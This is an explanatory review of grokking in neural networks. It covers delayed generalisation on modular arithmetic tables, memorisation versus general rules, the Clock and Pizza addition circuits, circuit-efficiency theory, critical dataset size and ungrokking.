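# Grokking and what determines whether a neural network learns a general rule or a narrow one

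## What is grokking, and what counts as learning the rule?

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new examples through a long period of further training, and then starts answering them correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking*, using small networks they trained at OpenAI on tables of arithmetic. The name comes from "grok", a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something so completely that the observer becomes part of it. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a team member forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation, and the network, which had seemed to be a failure, became accurate on unseen problems in the meantime.

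Most engineers would have stopped that run, since they usually end training once performance on new data starts to get worse. Besides the delay, grokking is useful for studying what determines whether a network learns a general rule or something narrower that fits the same data. A single network, trained on the same data throughout, moves from a solution that works only on its training examples to one that also works on examples it wasn't trained on, and researchers can examine the network at any point along the way.

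### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the outputs move closer to the right answers on a *training set* of examples. Researchers keep other examples back as a *test set* (Power and colleagues call theirs a validation set) and use them only to check whether the network generalises, meaning that it does well on examples it wasn't trained on.

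For each possible answer, the network computes a raw score called a *logit*. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The *loss* measures how bad the network's answers are. Tasks like these usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Accuracy is the fraction of examples where the right answer has the highest logit, so the loss can change a lot while accuracy stays the same.

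The *parameter norm*, ‖θ‖, is the overall size of the weights θ, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. *Weight decay* pulls the weights towards zero during training, commonly by adding a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026, *A Survey on Grokking*). It is one form of regularisation, a group of techniques for reducing overfitting, which means fitting the training set at the expense of new cases.

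*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner reach one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. The network's architecture, the training algorithm, the starting weights and any weight decay all contribute to it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It matters more for large language models than for the small networks here.

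### Three ways to fill in a table

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, 3 + 4 equals 2 because the count returns to 0 after 4. The table below shows 17 of the 25 possible sums and leaves the other eight blank.

| a + b (mod 5) | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **a = 1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
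| **a = 2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **a = 3** | 3 | ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **a = 4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | ? |

Suppose the 17 visible cells are the training set and the eight question marks are the test set. A network can score 100% in training by storing 17 answers, one for each pair. This is a *memorising solution*. It uses no pattern in the table, so it would work just as well if the table held random digits, and the network can only guess at the blanks, with about one chance in five of being right. The *general rule* is to add and take the remainder after dividing by five, and it fills every blank correctly. A network can also learn only part of the rule. If it stored the visible cells but treated a + b and b + a alike, it would recover four of the eight blanks and fail on the other four.

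Suppose we instead choose examples only from the fifteen cells of the full table whose plain sum is 4 or less, so that nothing wraps round. We train on ten of those cells and test on the other five. The rule "add, and answer 4 if the total goes past 4" is right on all fifteen, but wrong on all ten cells where the sum does wrap. This is a *narrow rule*, meaning that it agrees with the intended rule on inputs like the training data and differs from it elsewhere. A memorising network would fail the held-out test, but the narrow rule gets every test cell right because the test cells come from the same restricted part of the table as the training cells.

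Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned to use position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the data showed that shape was the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have learned this particular shortcut. This is a simple example of inductive bias.

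Published definitions do not always separate these cases. Bertolotti and Cazzola call a solution memorising when its training loss is near the best possible and its loss over *all* inputs is much higher. By this definition the stars-and-moons network memorised, although it handled thousands of possible pictures it had never received. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish rules that fail on new data of the same kind from rules that fail only on data of a different kind. Their distinction is more useful here because different tests expose the two failures.

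Models with similar test scores can learn different rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models scored about equally on held-out data from the training distribution but performed differently on stress tests under other conditions, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A bias common to all the training data would have produced the same fault in every model, so the arbitrary choices must have determined which rule each model learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines a model that predicts planetary orbits accurately, even for solar systems absent from its training. But the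 forces it predicts behind those orbits follow a nonsensical law that has little to do with Newton's.

### Why good generalisation needs an explanation

Neural networks can memorise their training data easily, so the larger puzzle is why they ever learn a general rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. A frog might now be labelled "truck", and no rule connected images to labels. An image classifier with about 1.65 million weights still fitted the random labels perfectly, with the same settings and only a modest multiple of the normal training time. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

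When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and it scored 85.75% on the test images. Zhang and colleagues had switched off weight decay and the other explicit regularisers in both runs. The network could therefore have memorised the whole training set, with no explicit regulariser to discourage it, but on natural data it learned something that carried over to new images.

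Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why this unsettled people. Classical statistical learning theory guarantees that training performance is a fair guide to performance on new data from the same source, provided the learner chooses from a sufficiently restricted class of functions. A class that can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels is not restricted enough. The theorems are still true, but they don't apply to such a class, so they don't explain why the network trained on true labels did so well.

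That leaves inductive bias, the tendency of training to reach some solutions rather than others. Many settings of the weights fit the training images perfectly but give different outputs on other images. A popular proposal is that training tends towards *simple* solutions, for instance those with a small parameter norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of a single model to good generalisation, and that calling these solutions "simple" makes a substantial assumption look like ordinary scientific method. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted handwritten digits with a kernel method, a simpler relative of neural networks, and found that an extra preprocessing step raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Norms computed on differently processed inputs are not strictly comparable, so this result does not refute the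 proposal. But it does mean that a small norm shouldn't be taken as a sign of the right rule without further argument.

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues studied the puzzle on problems small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each dataset was the full table of some operation a ∘ b = c. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials modulo 97, and products in S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. They represented each element as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no indication that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn a symbol's properties only from the equations containing it. The network was a transformer, the architecture that large language models use. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those in its symbol tables.

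For each run, the team trained the network on a random fraction of the table and tested it on all of the rest. Together the two sets cover every valid input, so a network that scores 100% on both has the right answer everywhere. Unlike with natural data, there are no other inputs on which a narrow rule could fail.

The best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on half the table. (Here x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y on a 97-hour clock. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one past a full turn.) Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. While it rose, the network gave less and less probability to the right answers on unseen equations, and anyone watching the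 loss would have concluded that more training was doing harm. Bertolotti and Cazzola divide grokking into a memorisation phase, a plateau and a generalisation phase. These phases fit the accuracy curves here, but test loss rose while test accuracy was nearly flat.

The time between high training accuracy and high test accuracy is the *generalisation delay*. Researchers use different thresholds for "high"; *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), for example, counts passes through the data from when training accuracy comes within 5% of its maximum to when test accuracy does. The choice of threshold hardly matters for the division run, because generalisation took roughly a thousand times as long as fitting. The effect is easy to reproduce. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports it again with the original architecture, on addition modulo 97 with half the table used for training.

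The length of this delay varies with the table and the split, though, and depends heavily on the amount of training data. In most supervised learning, less training data means a worse final result. Power and colleagues found that on S5, across a range of training fractions, final test accuracy stayed at 100% and the *time* to reach it grew instead. With about 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing 1% of the data added 40 to 50% to the median number of steps before test accuracy reached 99%. If that 1% means one point of the table, and the rate holds over the whole interval, going from 30 to 25% multiplies the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training set barely changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and if anything getting shorter with less data. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together. Grokking in these experiments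 occurred when the training set was just above the smallest size from which the network could generalise within the allotted steps.

The operation also mattered. Symmetric operations, where x ∘ y equals y ∘ x, tended to need less data than similar operations without that symmetry, much as in the five-hour table, where symmetry alone fills half the blanks. Power and colleagues suspect that the architecture helps here, since a transformer can treat the two orders alike by ignoring position. The network still generalised on a patchwork rule (divide if y is odd, subtract if y is even), but on some operations it did not generalise within the budget for those runs, normally 100,000 steps. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its training set, even with 95% of the table to learn from. The division run shows how much can happen after 100,000 steps. Still, the polynomial has a short, exact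 formula, so the existence of a compact rule does not by itself mean that training will find it.

A single network can evidently also learn a general rule together with a long list of exceptions to it. In one set of runs, the team gave some of the training equations wrong answers, drawn at random from other equations. The network always reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the wrong answers. With up to 1,000 wrong answers, it generalised to the unaltered test equations nearly as well as it did without them. Larger numbers of wrong answers seriously harmed generalisation.

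Of the training techniques that Power and colleagues compared on S5, weight decay had the largest effect. It more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, relative to most of the alternatives, whereas adding it to the same classifier in the CIFAR10 experiments raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. On S5, pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less. The team inferred that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Random noise in the updates helped too. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, had to fall within a range spanning about a factor of ten for the network to generalise.

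The million-step division run showed grokking without weight decay, so those results don't establish that weight decay is the cause. Power and colleagues left it out of that run on purpose, to show how late generalisation can begin. Several later theories give weight decay a central part in grokking, and any that use it to explain the delayed generalisation have to account for this run too.

Later work has not settled whether grokking requires weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives delayed generalisation without weight decay in a mathematical model, and lists earlier demonstrations from 2023 and 2024. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports networks that learn modular addition without weight decay, but they were trained on 80% of the table, and Power and colleagues' results suggest there would be little delay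 at that fraction anyway. By contrast, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), none of the ten runs at each of the two weakest weight decay settings grokked, while all ten did at each of several stronger settings.

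## What changes inside a network before its test accuracy rises?

Test accuracy barely moves during the plateau of a grokking run, so it can't show whether the network is changing inside. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one small network adds by examining its weights. They found that the network had built a method of addition well before its test accuracy rose.

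The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It turns each input number into a list of 128 learned values, called an *embedding*. An attention step combines the embeddings of the two inputs, and a layer of 512 neurons transforms the result. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (a function called ReLU). A final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits. The network fitted its training pairs early and reached nearly 100% test accuracy after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

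### Adding by going round a circle

The network adds numbers much as people add hours on a clock. It places the numbers from 0 to P − 1 at equal distances around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, called the *frequency*, is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on goes around the circle before it returns to 0. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the same place, the resulting angle is also the angle of the remainder when the sum is divided by P.

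The embeddings hold coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and not the angle itself. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the last weights then compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

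For example, 3 + 5 is 1 on a clock with seven hours. At frequency 1, the number 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give the sum coordinates (0.62, 0.78), the same as those of 1. So the answer 1 scores 1.00, but its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.62. The table gives the scores at each frequency and the totals after the network adds them.

| Frequencies | c = 1 (right) | c = 0 or 2 | c = 3 or 6 | c = 4 or 5 |
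|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| k = 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores a full point at every frequency, while each wrong answer scores high at one frequency and low at others, so the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three. Softmax turns a larger lead into a higher probability for the right answer, so the extra frequencies lower the loss.

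This matters much more on a larger clock, such as one with 113 numbers. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong one scores 0.998, so the network would need enormous weights to turn such a small lead into a confident answer. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' network learned, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that if a network picks frequencies at random, the number it needs to give the right answer a good lead over the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies give a lead of at least 0.4 with a probability of at least one half. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks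 also grew roughly logarithmically. Solutions with one frequency exist, but they were rare and appeared only at the edge of the training settings that worked. Some networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings learn every available frequency, which is about half as many as the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either learned embeddings or more layers cuts this to a handful, but they don't know why.

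### Evidence for the method

Nanda and colleagues first analyzed the embeddings with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network had received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so this regularity must have come from training.

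Nanda and colleagues then checked the formulas against the rest of the network. The weights between the neurons and the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55% of the weights' size. Along the matching directions in the neurons' outputs, they found cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as the identities require, and these two functions accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation there. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits over every combination of inputs and answers.

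A formula can closely fit a network's activity without describing how the network produces its answers, so the team used *ablation*, which means deleting part of a computation and measuring the effect. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions from the neurons' outputs and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. The network therefore depends on these frequencies, and the small remainder of its activity makes its predictions slightly worse.

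### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues had identified the network's method, they could look back through training to see when it began to form. They used two *progress measures*, quantities that change smoothly during training before performance suddenly changes.

*Restricted loss* is the network's loss when the team keeps only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies in its logits. It measures how well the addition circuit would perform by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training set when the team removes only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network could still answer its training questions without the circuit. A memorising solution spreads over many frequencies, so removing five of them hardly affects it.

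For the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. The network was storing answers, and the key frequencies contributed nothing. Nanda and colleagues call this phase *memorisation*.

Training and test loss both stayed flat from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. But excluded loss rose, which means that the network's outputs on the training data depended increasingly on the circuit and less on memorization. Restricted loss began to fall, and so did the sum of the squared weights. This phase, called *circuit formation*, took up most of the plateau.

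In the *cleanup* phase, from epoch 9,400 to about epoch 14,000, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply and test loss suddenly fell. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, since the circuit can produce the answers with smaller weights than storing them requires. Their networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other regulariser, although Power and colleagues' network grokked division without one.

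Test accuracy jumps so late because the circuit and the stored answers feed into the same logits. Both raise the right answer's logit on a training pair, but on an unseen pair only the circuit does so reliably, while the weights that store other pairs' answers add something arbitrary. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer 3 ahead of some wrong one, and the memorising weights push that wrong answer up by 5, so the network gets the pair wrong by a margin of 2. If the push shrinks to 4, the network is still wrong and accuracy doesn't change, but once it drops below 3, the right answer overtakes the wrong one. Many unseen pairs can change from wrong to right within a short stretch of training, because the same circuit and the same shrinking weights affect all of them. Restricted loss is computed with most of this interference removed from the logits, so it starts falling before the test loss.

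The last two phases overlap somewhat. Restricted loss kept falling through cleanup, so the circuit was still improving while the stored answers faded. The measures also depend on the five frequencies the finished network uses, which are unknown until training is over. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump in test accuracy will come.

The idea of looking for hidden progress came from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a 2022 paper by Boaz Barak and colleagues. They studied parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd or even. According to Nanda and colleagues, they proved that training amplifies a particular mechanism, and they defined a measure that improves smoothly before the visible change. Both studies are evidence against the suggestion that a network that has fitted its training data wanders at random among equally good settings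 until it happens on a general one.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The two identities contain products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), so a network that follows them literally has to multiply. Attention can do this, but a layer of ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of these networks, they held attention constant so that it only added the two embeddings. Those networks still learned to add perfectly. Zhong and colleagues called the method that uses multiplication the Clock, and concluded that the networks with constant attention used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

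The Pizza starts from the same circle but uses the point midway between a and b. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on a single line through the centre, so the network has only to find which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. It needs an absolute value to treat the two opposite slices alike, and two ReLU neurons can supply one, since |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score for an answer c is

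|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. It weakens the signal when they lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The second factor is the Clock's score. On the seven-hour clock, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three sums, while the Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively.

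When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Using several frequencies therefore has a further benefit for a network that relies on the Pizza, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention got 100% of sums right with three circles.

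The team then varied the strength of attention continuously and found that networks changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. The change came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. The team compared only networks with perfect validation accuracy, so accuracy could not show which method a network used.

Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings. The test was strict, but in some of the others they found numbers arranged along lines or more complicated curves, and they did not explain how those networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites the Clock and Pizza work as part of its evidence. The circle is the best-understood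 solution, but judging by Zhong and colleagues' figures, not every network that adds correctly has one.

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. McCracken and colleagues treat both as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. A prime such as 59 has no such factors, but a wave still groups numbers that lie close together on its circle. Each neuron in the first layer responds to one such group, and the answer is the number that belongs to the right group at every frequency.

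In networks of up to four layers without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with simple waves and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, this worked well only for the first layer, and later layers also needed terms in a + b. Their account is deliberately abstract, and they compare it to a search procedure that two programmers write with different data structures. Readers interested in those implementation details may find that the account omits the differences they care about.

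In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim that the input to a first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is approximately one wave in a plus one wave in b. They prove that if the two waves in each neuron have matching phases, the neurons at one frequency jointly encode the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons encode both points separately. Under the theorem's assumptions, the Clock cannot occur at this stage.

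They then looked at where neurons respond most strongly in hundreds of trained networks. With either kind of attention, the strongest responses lay near a = b, as they would if the phases matched. They also examined one frequency in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in its first-layer inputs at that frequency, and the points formed the Pizza's disc.

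This is good evidence against the idea that attention performs the multiplication before the neurons act, and it makes Nanda and colleagues' account of the middle step doubtful. The formula for the logits is not in dispute. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured also remain. The logit of the right answer depended heavily on a − b in their constant-attention example, and much less in their standard transformer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested only one modulus, 59, and trained on 90% of the table. These networks seem to use two variants of one algorithm, at least in the first layer.

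### Why training produces waves

The work so far describes the finished circuit. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, tries to derive it from how training changes the weights. His theory covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error.

In the first stage, *lazy learning*, the hidden neurons stay close to their random starting weights and only the output layer learns. With enough hidden neurons, the output layer can fit the training set on its own, so the network memorises. Hidden neurons change in response to the error signal from the output layer. This signal is noise at the start but later carries information about the right answers, partly because weight decay stops the output layer from fitting the training set exactly and so leaves a small, structured error.

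That error starts *independent feature learning*, in which each hidden neuron develops without regard to the others. Tian proves that a neuron with weights w then climbs an "energy" function,

E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖².

Here X contains the training inputs, σ(Xw) is the neuron's output on each of them, and Ỹ contains the right answers, shifted to have an average of zero. The energy is high when the neuron's output is strongly related to the right answer. For modular addition with an odd modulus, using the full table as data and σ(x) = x² as the activation, every peak of this function is a wave with a single frequency. Training that keeps raising a neuron's energy therefore turns it into one of the waves that Nanda and colleagues found, and the neuron's random starting weights influence which one.

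Tian also shows that, for a modulus M, a random sample of the order of M log M pairs from the full table of M² is enough to keep these peaks in place. A complete set of waves needs about 2M hidden neurons, compared with M² if each neuron memorises one pair. For M = 71, that is 140 neurons rather than 5,041.

In the last stage, *interactive feature learning*, the neurons begin to affect one another, and those with similar outputs push each other apart. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the remaining error corresponds to the missing ones, and the energy function keeps peaks only at those frequencies. This explains why the network learns the spread of frequencies that makes the right answer score higher than the others.

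The theory predicts that noise from the output layer's random starting weights slows learning in the hidden neurons, so starting those weights at zero should speed it up. Tian found that it did, by as much as ten times in deeper networks. However, the main theorems assume the squared activation, and the three stages rely on approximations that hold best near the start of training. The theory also doesn't include attention or softmax, so it gives a reason to expect waves in networks like Nanda and colleagues' but does not prove that they occur.

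*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) tested the claim that similar neurons push each other apart, using Tian's set-up with M = 71. For the 200 most similar pairs of neurons in each of five runs, Xu checked whether the interaction had the predicted sign. It did for about 87% of the pairs at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. In a single run with ReLU neurons, which the main theorems about waves don't cover, agreement reached 100% by epoch 500.

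### Detecting the change early

Computing restricted loss requires the finished network, so a useful warning would have to come from something an engineer can compute during training. Xu tested a signal based on how strongly recent weight updates concentrate in two directions. With the squared activation, it fired in all 15 runs that grokked and in none of the 15 control runs without weight decay. But it typically fired 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, and it never fired with ReLU neurons. A second measure gave advance warning, typically by 79 to 154 epochs, at the weight decay settings where the networks generalised within 600 epochs. But with ReLU neurons it fired at epoch 0, and Xu reports that it does not carry over to other settings.

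Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a signal that came early, the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR). Golwala computes it on held-out examples, using the network's internal values just before the last set of weights. The ratio is the average squared distance between the centres of groups with different answers, divided by the average squared spread of examples around their own group's centre. It rises when pairs with the same sum or product gather together and move away from the rest. Golwala treats the signal as triggered when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

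*Beyond Neural Collapse* gives some independent reason to look in the last layer, noting that it usually shows visible order before the embeddings settle. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, test accuracy passed 95% at around step 5,100, and the flag came an average of 950 steps earlier, with a standard deviation of 250. A similar flag based on the size of the weights came 450 steps too late.

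It is less clear how much warning this gives. Golwala measures the lead time to the point where accuracy reaches 95%, and accuracy may have started rising well before then. Computing the ratio also requires held-out examples with their correct answers, and anyone who has those can track the test loss directly.

Most of the results beyond multiplication modulo 97 come from one run per condition, and some don't fit Golwala's interpretation. He writes that the lead grows with the modulus, but it was 1,800 steps for modulus 43, 2,600 for 67, 500 for 97 and 800 for 113. On S5, ILDR led by 14,800 steps and the size of the weights led by 12,600, so the size of the weights is not always a late signal. All eight repeated runs eventually generalised, so they cannot show how often the flag would appear in a network that never generalises.

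## Why does more training data favour the rule over memorisation?

In a grokking run, the memorised answers and the general rule both fit the training set, so training accuracy can't explain why one replaces the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that this happens because they need weights of different sizes. A *circuit* there is any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and its *efficiency* is how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm.

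Nanda and colleagues had already used a difference of this kind to explain the cleanup phase. Varma and colleagues developed the idea into a theory with testable predictions about how the amount of training data affects learning.

### Larger logits from smaller weights

Training with weight decay minimises the loss

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L_CE is the cross-entropy and α is the strength of weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by the same number above one always lowers the cross-entropy, because every right answer's lead gets wider. But larger logits generally take larger weights, which raise the second term. Training settles where a further increase in the logits would add as much to the second term as it takes off the first.

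Suppose the network contains two circuits that give the same logits on the training set. The cross-entropy depends only on their combined output, so training can weaken one circuit and strengthen the other without changing the cross-entropy. But the norm falls as the more efficient circuit produces a larger share of the logits.

Suppose, for illustration, that the right answer requires a logit of 10, and that each unit of logit requires a norm of 2 from the memorising circuit but only 1 from the rule. Memorising alone then requires a squared norm of 20² = 400, and the rule alone requires 10² = 100. The total squared norm is smallest when the rule supplies 8 units of logit and the memorising circuit supplies 2, which gives 8² + 4² = 80.

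Whether a mixture of circuits has the lowest weight norm for a given output depends on how the norm grows with the output. In a simple ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so in a deep network a circuit that already produces a large output can produce a larger one with little increase in norm. Varma and colleagues prove that in their model only the most efficient circuit remains if κ is 2 or more. If κ is below 2, every circuit remains, and more efficient circuits contribute more to the output.

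Efficiency explains which circuit ends up stronger, but a delay needs something more. Varma and colleagues list three ingredients for grokking:

1. The network can form a circuit that generalises as well as one that memorises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

They used a small simulation to check that these are enough. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits, and training adjusted only how strongly each contributed to the logits. Both tables were right on the training set, but the memorising table gave confident wrong answers on test inputs. Each table's strength was the product of two numbers. The gradient on one number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value makes a circuit grow slowly.

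The simulation produced the usual grokking curves when the rule was efficient but slow to grow. The rule only began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising table while the total norm fell. When the team made the rule less efficient than memorising, the rule never grew and test loss stayed high. When they let both circuits grow at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay.

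The team set the efficiencies and speeds by hand, so the simulation doesn't show whether real networks have these ingredients. Nanda and colleagues' addition circuit is evidence that a generalising circuit can form and that it develops slowly, though Varma and colleagues leave open why.

### The critical dataset size

Memorising gets steadily less efficient as the training set grows, while a general rule's efficiency stays the same. Suppose a network has fitted its training set and we add one more example. A general rule already gives the right answer, so its weights can stay as they are. A memorising circuit will almost certainly get the new example wrong, and it needs a larger weight norm to store it.

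With only a handful of examples, storing them should take a smaller parameter norm than implementing a general method of addition. The two circuits become equally efficient at a larger number of examples, called the *critical dataset size*. The table again uses invented numbers. It assumes that, to produce a logit of 10 on every training example, the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 0.2 per example and the rule needs 60 in total.

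| Training examples | Squared norm to memorise | Squared norm for the rule | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60 | Memorising |
| 300 | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 200 | 60 | Rule |

The critical size here is 300. If we double α, the penalty on both circuits doubles and the crossing point stays at 300. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as it is above zero. The strength may still affect how long grokking takes.

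The crossing point can also be larger than the whole dataset. If the table in this example had only 250 entries, memorising would be more efficient than learning the rule even if the network trained on all of them. This may be why Power and colleagues' network never generalised on x³ + xy² + y when trained on 95% of the table, although they may have stopped training too early.

### Testing the prediction on modular addition

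Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on addition modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer. To measure efficiency, they needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on large parts of the real addition table. From the second group, they kept the networks in which the waves of the addition circuit made up over 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the weight decay so that they could compare the norms that different networks needed to produce the same logit.

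The results matched the prediction. As the training set grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, while the norm needed for the rule stayed the same. However, efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule. Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed affects which version of a circuit a network learns, for instance which frequencies it uses to add.

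Random labels may slightly exaggerate what a network needs to memorise real sums. A network can store a + b and b + a as a single fact, but not when their labels are unrelated. This should make little difference near the critical size, since only about one training pair in eight would have its mirror image in the training set.

More surprisingly, the theory predicts *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when its training set is cut to below the critical size. Memorising is then more efficient, even though the rule still fits every remaining example. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they were 100% accurate, then continued training them on a subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

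The change was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts. The team also tried nine other tasks that involved modular arithmetic or reordering objects. Many of these networks ungrokked too, and for most tasks the threshold again didn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

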